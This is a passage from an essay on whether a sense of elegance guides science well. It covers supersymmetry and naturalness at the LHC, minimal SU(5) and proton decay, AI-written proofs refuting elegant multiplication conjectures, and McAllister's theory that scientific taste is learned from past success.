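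| Chargino, a charged partner of the W and Higgs bosons | 1.1 TeV | Lightest superpartner no heavier than about 0.5 TeV |
| Slepton, partner of an electron or muon | 0.7 TeV | Lightest superpartner has no mass |

The gluino limit is about 25 times the Z mass. In *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) added collisions from 2022 and 2023 and again found no significant excess.

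These limits are less firm than they look, because each assumes a simplified model with only a few new particles and usually one way for them to decay. Constantin and colleagues examine a broader version of the theory with 19 parameters, in which superpartners decay in many ways and the signal is spread thinly over many searches. They find that the searches do not rule out some gluinos as light as 1 TeV and some top squarks as light as 400 GeV. Simplification can also make a limit too weak. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) calculates that the squark limit rises from 1.8 TeV in the usual model, which treats gluinos as too heavy to matter, to 2.8 TeV if gluinos are twice as heavy as squarks.

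Constantin and colleagues conclude that the LHC has not ruled out supersymmetry. They are right, partly because the superpartners could be far too heavy for any collider we can now build. But superpartners that heavy would no longer explain why the Higgs boson is light, which was the main reason to expect them at the LHC.

### Minimal SU(5) and the lifetime of the proton

Another elegant theory made a prediction that its supporters couldn't adjust so easily. The Standard Model describes the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces with three separate symmetries. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed replacing them with a single symmetry, SU(5), the smallest that contains all three.

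SU(5) puts the electron, the neutrino and three down antiquarks into one group of five, as the review *Grand Unified Theories* (2020) shows. The symmetry requires the electric charges in the group to add up to zero. The neutrino has no charge and the electron has a charge of −1, so each antiquark must have a charge of +1/3. The charges of the quarks follow, and a proton's charge exactly balances an electron's, as it must for atoms to be neutral. Physicists had known these charges for years, but SU(5) made them a consequence of its symmetry.

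SU(5) also adds 12 new force-carrying particles that can turn quarks into electrons or their antiparticles. Protons should therefore decay, for example into a positron and a pion. In the minimal version, the measured strengths of the forces fix the mass of the new particles, and theorists calculated that a proton should last at most a few times 10³¹ years on average. The universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old, but physicists can test the prediction by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so if the average lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 30 would decay each year.

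In 1983 physicists using a large water tank in an Ohio salt mine reported no such decays and put the lifetime above 6.5 × 10³¹ years. Super-Kamiokande, a larger detector in Japan, has since raised the limit for the positron-and-pion decay to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026), another Super-Kamiokande study, found no significant sign of protons turning into a positron or antimuon and an invisible particle.

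Minimal SU(5) left physicists little to adjust, so they learned within a decade that it was wrong. Many then moved to larger symmetries that allow longer proton lifetimes. The simplest supersymmetric model, by contrast, adds 105 parameters, so a null result usually rules out only some combinations of their values.

### Hossenfelder's charge

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder blames such failures on physicists' habit of choosing theories for simplicity, naturalness and elegance. When an experiment finds nothing, she argues, they amend the theory and carry on. By her account, this approach has occupied thousands of scientists for about 40 years and cost billions of dollars in experiments, without a major breakthrough in the foundations of physics. She makes the case in her 2018 book *Lost in Math* and more briefly in *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth*, an essay republished by Erraticus.

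Hossenfelder contrasts supersymmetry with the Higgs boson. Without the Higgs boson or something like it, calculations in the Standard Model give impossible probabilities, greater than 1. Physicists therefore knew before they built the LHC that it would reveal something new. A theory without superpartners has no such contradiction. She thinks progress usually comes from resolving contradictions, as when Einstein reconciled mechanics with electromagnetism, and that repairing a perceived lack of beauty is a waste of time.

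Butterfield agrees with Hossenfelder that research in fundamental physics should be more diverse, but he distinguishes being stuck from being lost. General relativity and the Standard Model have passed nearly every test, so physicists have few contradictions to work on and need another way to choose what to do next. Supersymmetry could be worth studying even if it doesn't describe nature, because it helps theorists understand quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model.

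This is a good defence of working on supersymmetry, but a weaker one of the expectations that physicists attached to it. Butterfield says it would be wrong to say that physicists predicted superpartners at the LHC, and that they "would have been pleased to see" them. But Kane's statement and the analyses of 2007 and 2008 were more definite.

In *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics*, Branahl (2024) supports much of Hossenfelder's case but explains the failures differently. He examines simplicity, symmetry, elegance and inevitability, and argues that all four stem from a wish for simplicity, whose meaning keeps changing. Murray Gell-Mann's quarks reduced both the number of principles and the number of particles. Supersymmetry adds one principle but doubles the number of particles, so the two counts conflict. Branahl also separates criteria that guide theorists as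 they build a theory, such as symmetry, from elegance and inevitability. Theorists tend to notice those two afterwards, so hindsight can distort their judgment of them.

Branahl disagrees with Hossenfelder about grand unification, the family of theories that includes SU(5). He considers it a legitimate physical problem, provided that the theories are testable, because it could explain facts such as the exact charges of particles. Minimal SU(5) met both conditions and still failed, which is a normal outcome for a good research problem.

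Branahl's evidence has a gap. He notes that experiments haven't supported the less elegant "minimal models" either, which add as few particles as possible. If every proposal beyond the Standard Model has failed, the failures show that elegance was not enough, but they don't show that elegant proposals do worse. He also discusses naturalness only briefly, although he thinks it shaped the field more than the other four criteria.

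### Naturalness as a physical principle

The philosophy master's thesis *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (Dijkstra, 2018) defines naturalness as the expectation that physics at one scale doesn't depend sensitively on details at a vastly different scale, and argues that this expectation isn't a matter of taste. Engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe without knowing about quarks, and science would be much harder if they couldn't. A Higgs mass that depends on the 34th digit of a number set at 10¹⁹ GeV violates this expectation.

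The expectation has some successes behind it. The energy stored in an electron's own electric field grows at shorter distances, and in classical physics it would exceed the electron's whole mass-energy at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. Some new effect had to appear before that distance was reached, and one did. The positron that Dirac predicted brings in effects that cancel most of this energy. Nobody used the argument to predict the positron, so it counts only as a success in hindsight. The charm quark is better evidence. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee calculated that the difference between the masses of two particles called kaons would be far larger than the tiny value measured unless a fourth quark of about 1.5 GeV limited it. Experimenters found signs of such a quark that November.

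Hossenfelder replies that calling a cancellation unlikely requires a probability for each possible value of a constant of nature. Physicists have only one universe to observe, so they have no obvious way to obtain such probabilities. Butterfield shares this worry and illustrates it with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. If the Earth goes round the sun, the stars should appear to shift during the year. Brahe saw no shift, so either the Earth stood still or the stars were extremely far away. He rejected the second possibility because he thought such a distance was out of proportion. The nearest star is in fact about 30,000 times as far away as the planets.

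Dijkstra can partly avoid the objection because dependence between scales is a matter of sensitivity, which physicists can calculate without assigning probabilities. He also rejects the Barbieri–Giudice measure as a poor version of the principle. It makes the proton's mass look finely tuned, since that mass is very sensitive to the strength of the strong force at high energies, but physicists understand why the proton is so light and see no problem there. The problem of the Higgs boson's mass remains even if, as another objection holds, the cutoff is only a device for doing calculations, because real heavy particles that interact with the Higgs, such as those in SU(5), would produce the same enormous corrections.

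But even if naturalness is a physical principle, it doesn't have to be true. Dijkstra says nobody has found a compelling reason why the laws of nature must separate neatly by scale. The cosmological constant appears to violate naturalness by a larger factor than the Higgs mass does. Physicists knew this before the LHC started, so they had reason to keep their expectations about superpartners tentative.

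### What the null results refute

The null results have different implications for naturalness as evidence that superpartners exist and for naturalness as a reason to look for them. Suppose that a physicist in 2008, persuaded by naturalness, gave a 50% chance to superpartners within the LHC's reach, and that the experiments had a 90% chance of finding any that existed. After the null results, that physicist's estimate should be about 9%. A more cautious physicist who started at 10% should now be at about 1%. Both should have lost most of their confidence, but the first physicist's estimate falls further, by about 41 percentage points compared with 9.

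These numbers are invented, but the evidence does count against more than supersymmetry. Other natural explanations of the Higgs mass, such as extra dimensions or a Higgs boson made of smaller parts, also led physicists to expect new particles at around 1 TeV, and none has appeared. This is evidence against the general claim that whatever keeps the Higgs boson light must produce new particles near that energy. It is weaker evidence against naturalness in other parts of physics, where the charm quark still counts in its favour.

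It was reasonable even for a cautious physicist to look for superpartners. The LHC had to be built to find the Higgs boson or whatever took its place, so searching the same collisions for superpartners cost relatively little, and finding them would have roughly doubled the number of known particles. The case for further searches is weaker, because experiments have now largely explored the masses the original argument pointed to. Supporters have revised the argument. Zhang's standard allows heavy top squarks and gluinos but still requires higgsinos below about 350 GeV, which are hard to detect because they can decay while releasing very little energy. This is a real prediction, but the standard behind it is more lenient than the one Barbieri and Giudice set in 1988.

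The preference itself has survived. Greco (2026), in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, credits supersymmetry with "elegant solutions" and says naturalness favours superpartners light enough for the LHC to produce.

### The cost of a shared taste

A heuristic that is reasonable for one physicist can harm a field when everyone uses it. Suppose that 20 research groups each have a 10% chance of choosing the right approach. If they choose independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If shared taste leads all 20 to choose the same approach, the chance is 90%, even though an average of two groups are right in both cases. Particle physicists never agreed this completely, but Hossenfelder's complaint about concentration has merit even if naturalness was a sensible guide for each of them.

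Slow experiments make the problem worse. Physicists waited 22 years after Barbieri and Giudice's paper for the LHC's first high-energy collisions, and longer for collisions near its design energy. Conover (2026), in *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*, reports that the collider has shut down for an upgrade and should restart in 2030. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* estimates that the upgrade will extend the reach for squarks only from 1.8 to 2.4 TeV in the usual simplified model. A proposed 85 TeV collider could reach 12 TeV, but it is decades away.

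Before experiments can test a theory, physicists who share a taste train students, review papers and decide whom to hire, and an AI model trained on what they cite would learn the same taste. Minimal SU(5) lost its appeal as a description of nature soon after experimenters tested it. But particle physicists used naturalness for decades, and it became part of how they judge one another's work, before results from the LHC could show that they had relied on it too heavily.

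## Fast multiplication: elegant conjectures refuted by AI proofs

Two conjectures about how fast multiplication can be done, one for whole numbers and one for matrices, stayed open for about half a century, and many experts believed them partly because they were beautiful. In October and November 2026, OpenAI published AI-written proofs that both are false. These cases are better evidence about elegance than most episodes in physics, because experts recorded their aesthetic reasons before anyone knew the answers.

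### Multiplying whole numbers

The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications. In 1960 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar that no general method could do better. Within a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old in the seminar, found a faster one, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover the Perfect Way to Multiply* recounted in 2019.

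Karatsuba's method replaces four multiplications with three. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method calculates 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1. Karatsuba's method calculates only 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, which is the sum of the two missing products, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half, then splits the halves, and so on. Saving one multiplication in four at every level reduces the total for two n-digit numbers to about n^1.58.

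In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a multiplication method that needs about n × log n × log(log n) steps. Log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, so it is about 30 when n is a billion. They conjectured that the fastest possible method needs about n × log n steps. They had a hunch that such a basic operation must have a more elegant limit than the one they had reached. Martin Fürer, who improved on their method in 2007, described a general consensus, on aesthetic grounds, that "such an important operation requires a nice complexity bound". He added that in his experience the mathematics of basic things always turns out to be elegant.

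| Method | Steps for n digits | Steps for a billion digits, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| School method | n² | 10¹⁸ |
| Karatsuba, 1960 | n^1.58 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Schönhage and Strassen, 1971 | n log n log log n | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven, 2019 | n log n | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an n log n algorithm in 2019, which proved half of the conjecture. The hunch had given researchers an achievable target 48 years earlier. Nobody had proved the other half, that n log n is the limit. A group at Aarhus University in Denmark had shown only that it would follow from another unproven conjecture.

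On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated papers on 372 open problems. One paper gives an algorithm that multiplies integers in about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that most of the other results were expected to be true, while this one was not. The new algorithm builds directly on the one he published with van der Hoeven, so work inspired by the first half of the conjecture helped to refute the second.

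The saving has no practical use. Halving the number of steps would require (log n)^ε to equal 2, so log n would have to be 2 raised to the power 2¹⁸². No computer could store a number with that many digits. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous, because any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows log(log n), the entire gain researchers made between 1971 and 2019. The conjecture ruled out any saving of this kind, so it is false. If the Aarhus group's argument is correct, the conjecture they relied on is false too.

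### The matrix multiplication exponent

Matrices are tables of numbers, like the ones Dirac used in his equation for the electron. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns produces a third of the same size. The textbook method computes each entry of the product from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, which takes n multiplications. The product has n² entries, so the method takes n³ multiplications in total.

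In 1969 Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. A large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are smaller matrices, so the same method can be applied at every level, which reduces the total for n-by-n matrices to about n^2.81 steps. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. It can't be less than 2, because writing down the answer takes n² steps.

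By 2024 researchers had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and many expected it to reach 2. In 2021 Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology said in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful". He also said that scientific thinking is hard to distinguish from wishful thinking here.

Some researchers doubted that the exponent was 2. Strassen, whose 1971 conjecture about whole numbers rested on a feeling for elegance, answered "no, no, no, no, no" when a colleague asked him whether it could be. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express extreme confidence in 2 over the decades. He was sceptical because they had no strong argument for it, though he had none for a higher value either.

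The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. In early October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that matrices can be multiplied with that exponent. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the proof for human readers. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. The product of two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million entries, but computing it takes at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, not counting additions.

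Maier (2026) outlines the argument for the lower limit in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A method that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could repeatedly compress certain networks of small tables. These networks test whether the words in a list are all different, and a separate proof shows that the resources they need can't fall below a certain level. Repeated compression would push them below that level, so no such method exists. The value 9/4 comes from geometry. The proof assigns a "price", which behaves like a distance, to the way the tables share their indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle, and the critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms.

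The answer is still a tidy number. Aaronson was surprised that it is even rational, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Someone who expected only "a simple fraction" can claim to have been right, but four fractions with denominators of 5 or less lie in the range from 2 to the old record of 2.371: 2, 11/5, 9/4 and 7/3. A preference for tidy numbers gives no reason to pick one over the others, and the people who did choose on grounds of beauty chose 2. The tripod might have given them a reason to prefer 9/4, but nobody knew about it.

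Whole numbers can be multiplied faster than the elegant conjecture allowed, but matrices can't be multiplied as fast as the elegant conjecture for them predicted. A researcher trying to correct for too strong a preference for elegance would therefore not have known whether to expect multiplication to be faster or slower than conjectured.

The belief that ω equals 2 still did some good, because it encouraged researchers to look for faster methods, and they found them, although 2 itself was out of reach. It is also hard to blame the belief for the lack of progress towards proving that ω is greater than 2, since sceptics were stuck too. Before November the best lower limits were still only constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², which do not show that the exponent is above 2. Aaronson had never expected a proof that ω is greater than 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous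 open problem in computer science.

### What the Fourier transform adds

Fast methods for multiplying whole numbers rely on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal, such as a recorded sound, as a combination of waves. The fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, handles N samples in about N log N operations. Cook (2026) writes in *Faster Fourier Transform* that this had seemed the best possible. OpenAI's October release lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³, and on 24 November OpenAI established that the minimum for linear circuits is about N times the square root of log N.

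Each gate in a linear circuit multiplies each of two available values by a constant and adds the results. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) gives the example of a million samples, for which log N is about 20 and the square root of log N is about 4.5. Ignoring constant factors, the minimum is therefore about 4.5 million gates rather than 20 million.

This result does not mean that whole numbers can be multiplied in n times the square root of log n steps. A gate may use any constant, with unlimited precision, at no extra cost. The theory of whole-number multiplication charges for every operation on a single bit, so a circuit with few gates could still be expensive. The three results count different things:

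| Task | What is counted | Earlier expectation | What OpenAI proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply n-digit whole numbers | Operations on single bits | n log n is the minimum | The minimum is lower |
| Fourier transform of N samples | Weighted sums of two values | N log N is the minimum | The minimum is about N√(log N) |
| Multiply n-by-n matrices | Arithmetic operations on exact numbers | The exponent is 2 | The exponent is 9/4 |

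The expectation about the Fourier transform rested less on beauty. Researchers had failed for six decades to improve the power of the logarithm, and in 1973 Jacques Morgenstern had proved that N log N is the minimum if no constant in the circuit is larger than one in absolute value. These were respectable reasons, but the expectation was still wrong. Since more ordinary reasoning also led to errors, it would be unfair to blame aesthetic judgment in particular.

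### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better when n is large, with the number of pairs growing as n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, and Erdős conjectured that this is true of any arrangement.

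OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. These produce a grid in many dimensions, which the proof projects onto the plane. The result looks nothing like a square grid and is too intricate to draw.

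Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, said that the proof uses number theory "in an elegant and clever way". Most mathematicians seem to have believed the conjecture because nobody had found a better arrangement than the square grid and because related results for other kinds of distance supported it. The case is therefore weak evidence about elegant conjectures, but it shows that experts can admire the refutation of something they believed. Symmetry made the grid an attractive candidate, and the model also used symmetry, in more dimensions, to find the better arrangement.

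Belief in the conjecture affected what people worked on. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematicians had spent more effort trying to prove it than trying to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks that the experts who studied the AI proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Several of these experts said that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer, because it would probably have required new ideas that apply elsewhere. That made it sensible to work on a proof, but it wasn't evidence that one exists.

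### Results that came out as expected

Some of the most famous results of the same months confirmed what experts believed. Listing only the refuted conjectures would therefore understate how reliable a sense of elegance is, just as telling only the success stories about Dirac overstates it.

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single straight line. Bernhard Riemann called it "very probable" in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's models, proved a generalised version with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A straight line is a very tidy arrangement, so this counts as a success for elegance. But mathematicians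 also had numerical evidence, because computers had found trillions of these zeros on the line and none off it.

Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two numbers calculated from a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The permanent is much harder to compute, even though its formula looks simpler. Computing the determinant of an n-by-n matrix takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the new proofs rule out any such power for the permanent. Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in the late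 1970s.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts, and found that 95 of the top 300 had been resolved since May. Explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people obtained over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up a third of both groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372, or 21%).

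Binder's figures show neither fewer disproofs from the models than from people nor more. One might expect fewer if the models had simply agreed with the mathematicians whose papers they learned from, and more if they had favored unpopular answers. The figures are only a rough test, though, because some conjectures have few believers, so disproving them isn't a surprise, and a proof can be as unexpected as a disproof. OpenAI's multiplication algorithm is a positive construction, yet it surprised Harvey more than most counterexamples would have. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for elegance from these figures, because they don't record which conjectures experts had found beautiful.

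The problems that AI has solved may also differ from those it hasn't. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures. OpenAI's October release is better than most, since Leech and colleagues report that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. But more than nine in ten of these still had no result, and elegant conjectures could be more or less common among them than among the solved problems.

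### Different answers without different taste

OpenAI's models were trained on papers and textbooks by researchers who mostly expected n log n, and many of whom expected an exponent of 2, but the models proved otherwise. The matrix and Fourier results were checked in Lean, which tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of its elegance or agreement with experts. Training can bias a model toward a conjecture, but the model can still refute it if someone lets it try and the proof is judged only on its validity.

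The models may have thought the conjectures just as likely and just as beautiful as mathematicians did, and looked for disproofs because trying was cheap, so their success doesn't show that their taste differed. Say that a mathematician and a model both give a conjecture a 95% chance of being true, and that a serious attempt to disprove a false conjecture works one time in ten. Then one attempt in 200 will succeed on average. Binder estimates that a mathematician needs about 0.37 years for one paper's worth of research, and that typical AI solutions for which there are data cost an average of $110 in computing. At those rates, 200 attempts would take a mathematician 74 years and cost an AI company $22,000. The odds of success are made up, and failed attempts may cost more than successful ones, but the gap is so large that the mathematician would still be right to work on something else and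 the company would still be right to run the search.

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who contributed to the companion paper on unit distances, gives a similar explanation. He says AI systems can keep going for longer than mathematicians, and in more treacherous territory, without getting overwhelmed.

The proofs are mixed evidence on whether the model prefers elegance. Alon found elegance in the unit distance proof, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called the central construction of another proof "alien craziness", in messages quoted by Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*. That proof, from the October release, established the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years and still thinks there may be one that uses a more natural construction.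 Both proofs could have come from a model with no preference for elegance, or from one that tried elegant constructions first and turned to strange ones when they failed. Outsiders have little evidence for deciding between these explanations, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems.

The models also worked on problems selected by human taste, even where the answers went against that taste. Erdős, Strassen and other mathematicians had chosen these problems, often because they found them simple and natural, and OpenAI then chose which of them to give the models.

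The models could try ideas with little effort and have the results checked reliably, which protected them from any bias they had learned. An automated system that has to choose a few ideas for expensive experiments would have less protection. If such a system had ranked research proposals in September 2026 by how plausible experts found them, it would probably have put a plan to multiply whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps near the bottom.

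## McAllister's theory that scientific taste is learned from success

Martin Fürer argued that multiplication ought to have an elegant limit because the mathematics of basic things had always turned out to be elegant. James McAllister argues that scientists in general form their taste from experience in this way. He proposed the idea in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (1989) and developed it in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). If he is right, a community's sense of elegance is a rough summary of which theories have worked so far.

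### How a community forms its taste

McAllister argues that some good rules for judging theories follow from the goal of science, while others come from experience. If scientists want theories that fit the observations, they should want theories that agree with existing data, predict new phenomena and don't contradict themselves. They can know this without a track record. But medical researchers conceal from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug because trials have worked better that way, which nobody could have deduced from the goal of science alone. Banks also learn from experience when they check which properties, such as salary or savings, went with repayment among past borrowers, and lend to applicants who have them.

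McAllister thinks that scientists treat theories much as banks treat borrowers, usually without noticing. He calls the procedure the aesthetic induction, and it has four steps:

1. Scientists judge how successful each theory has been, using the rules that follow from the goal of science.
2. For each aesthetic property P, such as a particular kind of symmetry, they combine the records of the current and recent theories that had it. McAllister calls the result E_P.
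3. They give the property a weight, W_P, in proportion to E_P. The full list of weights is the community's aesthetic canon. Most properties have a weight of zero.
4. They find a new theory beautiful if its properties have high weights, and they expect it to succeed.

The properties McAllister has in mind are symmetry, simplicity, the use of an analogy or model, ease of visualising, and agreement with a general view of the world such as determinism. His fullest example is the nineteenth-century taste for mechanical explanations, which grew as physicists succeeded with mechanical models of elasticity, fluids and heat. In 1884 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told an audience in Baltimore that understanding a subject in physics means being able to make a mechanical model of it. This taste led physicists to build models of electricity and magnetism out of imaginary rods, wheels and springs.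 It lasted for some time after the successes ended, but as physicists discovered more electrical phenomena, the models became absurdly complicated and most physicists gave them up.

### A toy version

An invented example shows where the delay comes from. A community gives some property a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5 because it has no record to go on. Each new theory with the property gets a score of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the weight then moves a tenth of the way towards that score:

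new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (score − old weight)

The first 20 theories all succeed. After that, the property stops being a good sign, and only 30% of the theories with it succeed. To keep the arithmetic simple, each of these later theories scores 0.3, the average.

| Theories with the property | Weight |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 |
| 10 successes | 0.83 |
| 20 successes | 0.94 |
| 5 more, at a success rate of 0.3 | 0.68 |
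| 11 more | 0.501 |
| 12 more | 0.48 |
| 20 more | 0.38 |

The weight takes 12 theories to fall below 0.5, the value for an untried property. Until then, the community prefers a property that now fails seven times out of ten to an untried one.

The length of the delay depends on how quickly the community forgets. If it counted every past theory equally, the weight would not fall below 0.5 until the 51st theory of the bad period. If the weight moved halfway towards each new score, two theories would be enough. But a community that learned so fast would overreact to bad luck, since a single failure would cut the weight from almost 1 to about 0.5. McAllister allows for communities that count recent results more heavily than old ones, but no rate of forgetting removes both the delay and the overreaction.

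The delay also depends on how often results arrive, because the rule counts theories, not years. A computer program might run twelve tests in a minute, while particle physicists might need several decades. This kind of delay may be why naturalness kept its appeal through years of null results at the Large Hadron Collider.

McAllister also describes a feedback loop that the example leaves out. Scientists who admire a property look for more theories that have it, so they collect more evidence about that property than about its rivals. If some of those theories succeed, scientists give the property even more weight and it becomes fashionable, while a better property could go untested.

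### Revolutions as breaks with the canon

A learned taste is conservative, because scientists come to admire a new kind of theory only after it has succeeded. McAllister uses this to explain scientific revolutions. The historian Thomas Kuhn had argued that science alternates between calm periods, in which researchers share a set of standards, and revolutions that overturn those standards. This raised the worry that scientists have no lasting standard for judging whether a revolution is progress. McAllister replies that revolutions overturn only the aesthetic standards, and that scientists on both sides still want theories to fit the data.

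In calm periods, successful theories resemble earlier ones, so taste and evidence favor the same choices. Scientists split when the most successful new theory has unfamiliar properties. Conservatives keep to the canon and accept a poorer fit to the data, while progressives follow the data and may say they no longer care about beauty. The gap in performance grows until most conservatives give in. A new canon then forms around the winning theory, and in time it causes the same kind of split.

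McAllister's main example is quantum mechanics. Max Planck and Einstein disliked it because it gave up determinism, while Niels Bohr and his allies accepted it because it worked. The model also reclassifies some famous episodes. McAllister doesn't count Copernicus's astronomy as a revolution, because it put the sun at the centre but kept the traditional circles. He does count Kepler's, which replaced the circles with ellipses, and he counts quantum mechanics but not relativity. These verdicts depend partly on how one defines a revolution, so they aren't much evidence for the model.

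### Einstein's and Whitehead's theories of gravity

Testing whether taste affects scientists' choices is difficult because the more elegant theory often fits the data better too. Desmet's *Out of Season* examines a case in which two theories fitted the data equally well. Between 1920 and 1922, the British mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published an alternative to general relativity. For about half a century, experimenters could test only predictions that the two theories shared. Yet British physicists took up Einstein's theory and neglected Whitehead's, even though Whitehead had friends among the country's leading physicists and mathematicians.

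Desmet explains this by the aesthetic induction. In 1919 Arthur Eddington announced that starlight bends near the sun by about the amount Einstein had predicted. This spectacular success led British physicists to value the properties of Einstein's theory more highly. When Whitehead's theory appeared, it seemed less inevitable, less comprehensive and less economical. In 1933 Eddington said that Whitehead's insight had been superior in some respects but had come "out of season" for the physicist.

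The case fits McAllister's model, but it also has a simpler explanation. Einstein had made his prediction before the eclipse, whereas Whitehead's theory came afterwards and predicted nothing new that anyone could then check, so physicists had little reason to learn it, regardless of its aesthetic qualities. Desmet also bases some of the aesthetic judgments on imagining how an average British physicist of the 1920s would have applied McAllister's criteria. The opinions of the same physicists before and after 1919 would be better evidence, since the model implies that the eclipse results led them to admire the properties of Einstein's theory.

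The physicists' choice turned out well. In 1971 Clifford Will calculated that Whitehead's theory implies tides in the solid Earth that instruments don't detect. But a single good outcome can't show that their taste was reliable.

### Whether a learned taste can lead towards the truth

McAllister doubts that scientists have yet found an aesthetic property that correlates with success, but he still defends the aesthetic induction. If such a property exists, tracking the record of past theories is at least as likely as any other method to reveal it. If none exists, no method will find one, so scientists lose nothing by trying.

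Fu objects that theorists who choose by taste may go astray. This is right about using the record of past success to choose theories, though merely keeping the record does very little harm. In McAllister's own account of revolutions, the harm comes when conservatives reject the theory that best fits the data.

Theo Kuipers makes a stronger claim for taste in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?* He divides the aesthetic induction into an emotional part and an intellectual part. The emotional part resembles the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more as they meet them more often. Kuipers tested this informally on an audience of 30, using a television series' opening sequence of an older couple dancing a tango. About half had seen the series several times, and 80% of them found the sequence particularly beautiful, compared with 40% of the others. This is weak evidence, since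 people who disliked the series may have stopped watching it. Fu cites a later experiment in which seeing bad paintings repeatedly made people like them less, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

The intellectual part is the expectation that a property that has gone with success before will do so again. To connect this expectation with truth, Kuipers treats a theory as the set of situations it allows, and the truth as the set of situations that nature allows. One theory is closer to the truth than another if it allows every real possibility the other allows and at least one more, and rules out every impossible situation the other rules out and at least one more.

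Suppose, for example, that nature allows only symmetrical orbits. Theory Y also allows only symmetrical orbits, while theory X allows some lopsided ones. X can't be closer to the truth than Y, because it allows impossible orbits that Y rules out. Y isn't necessarily closer than X either, because it may rule out some real orbits that X allows. Symmetry is therefore a reason to reject the claim that X is the better theory, but it doesn't show that Y is better.

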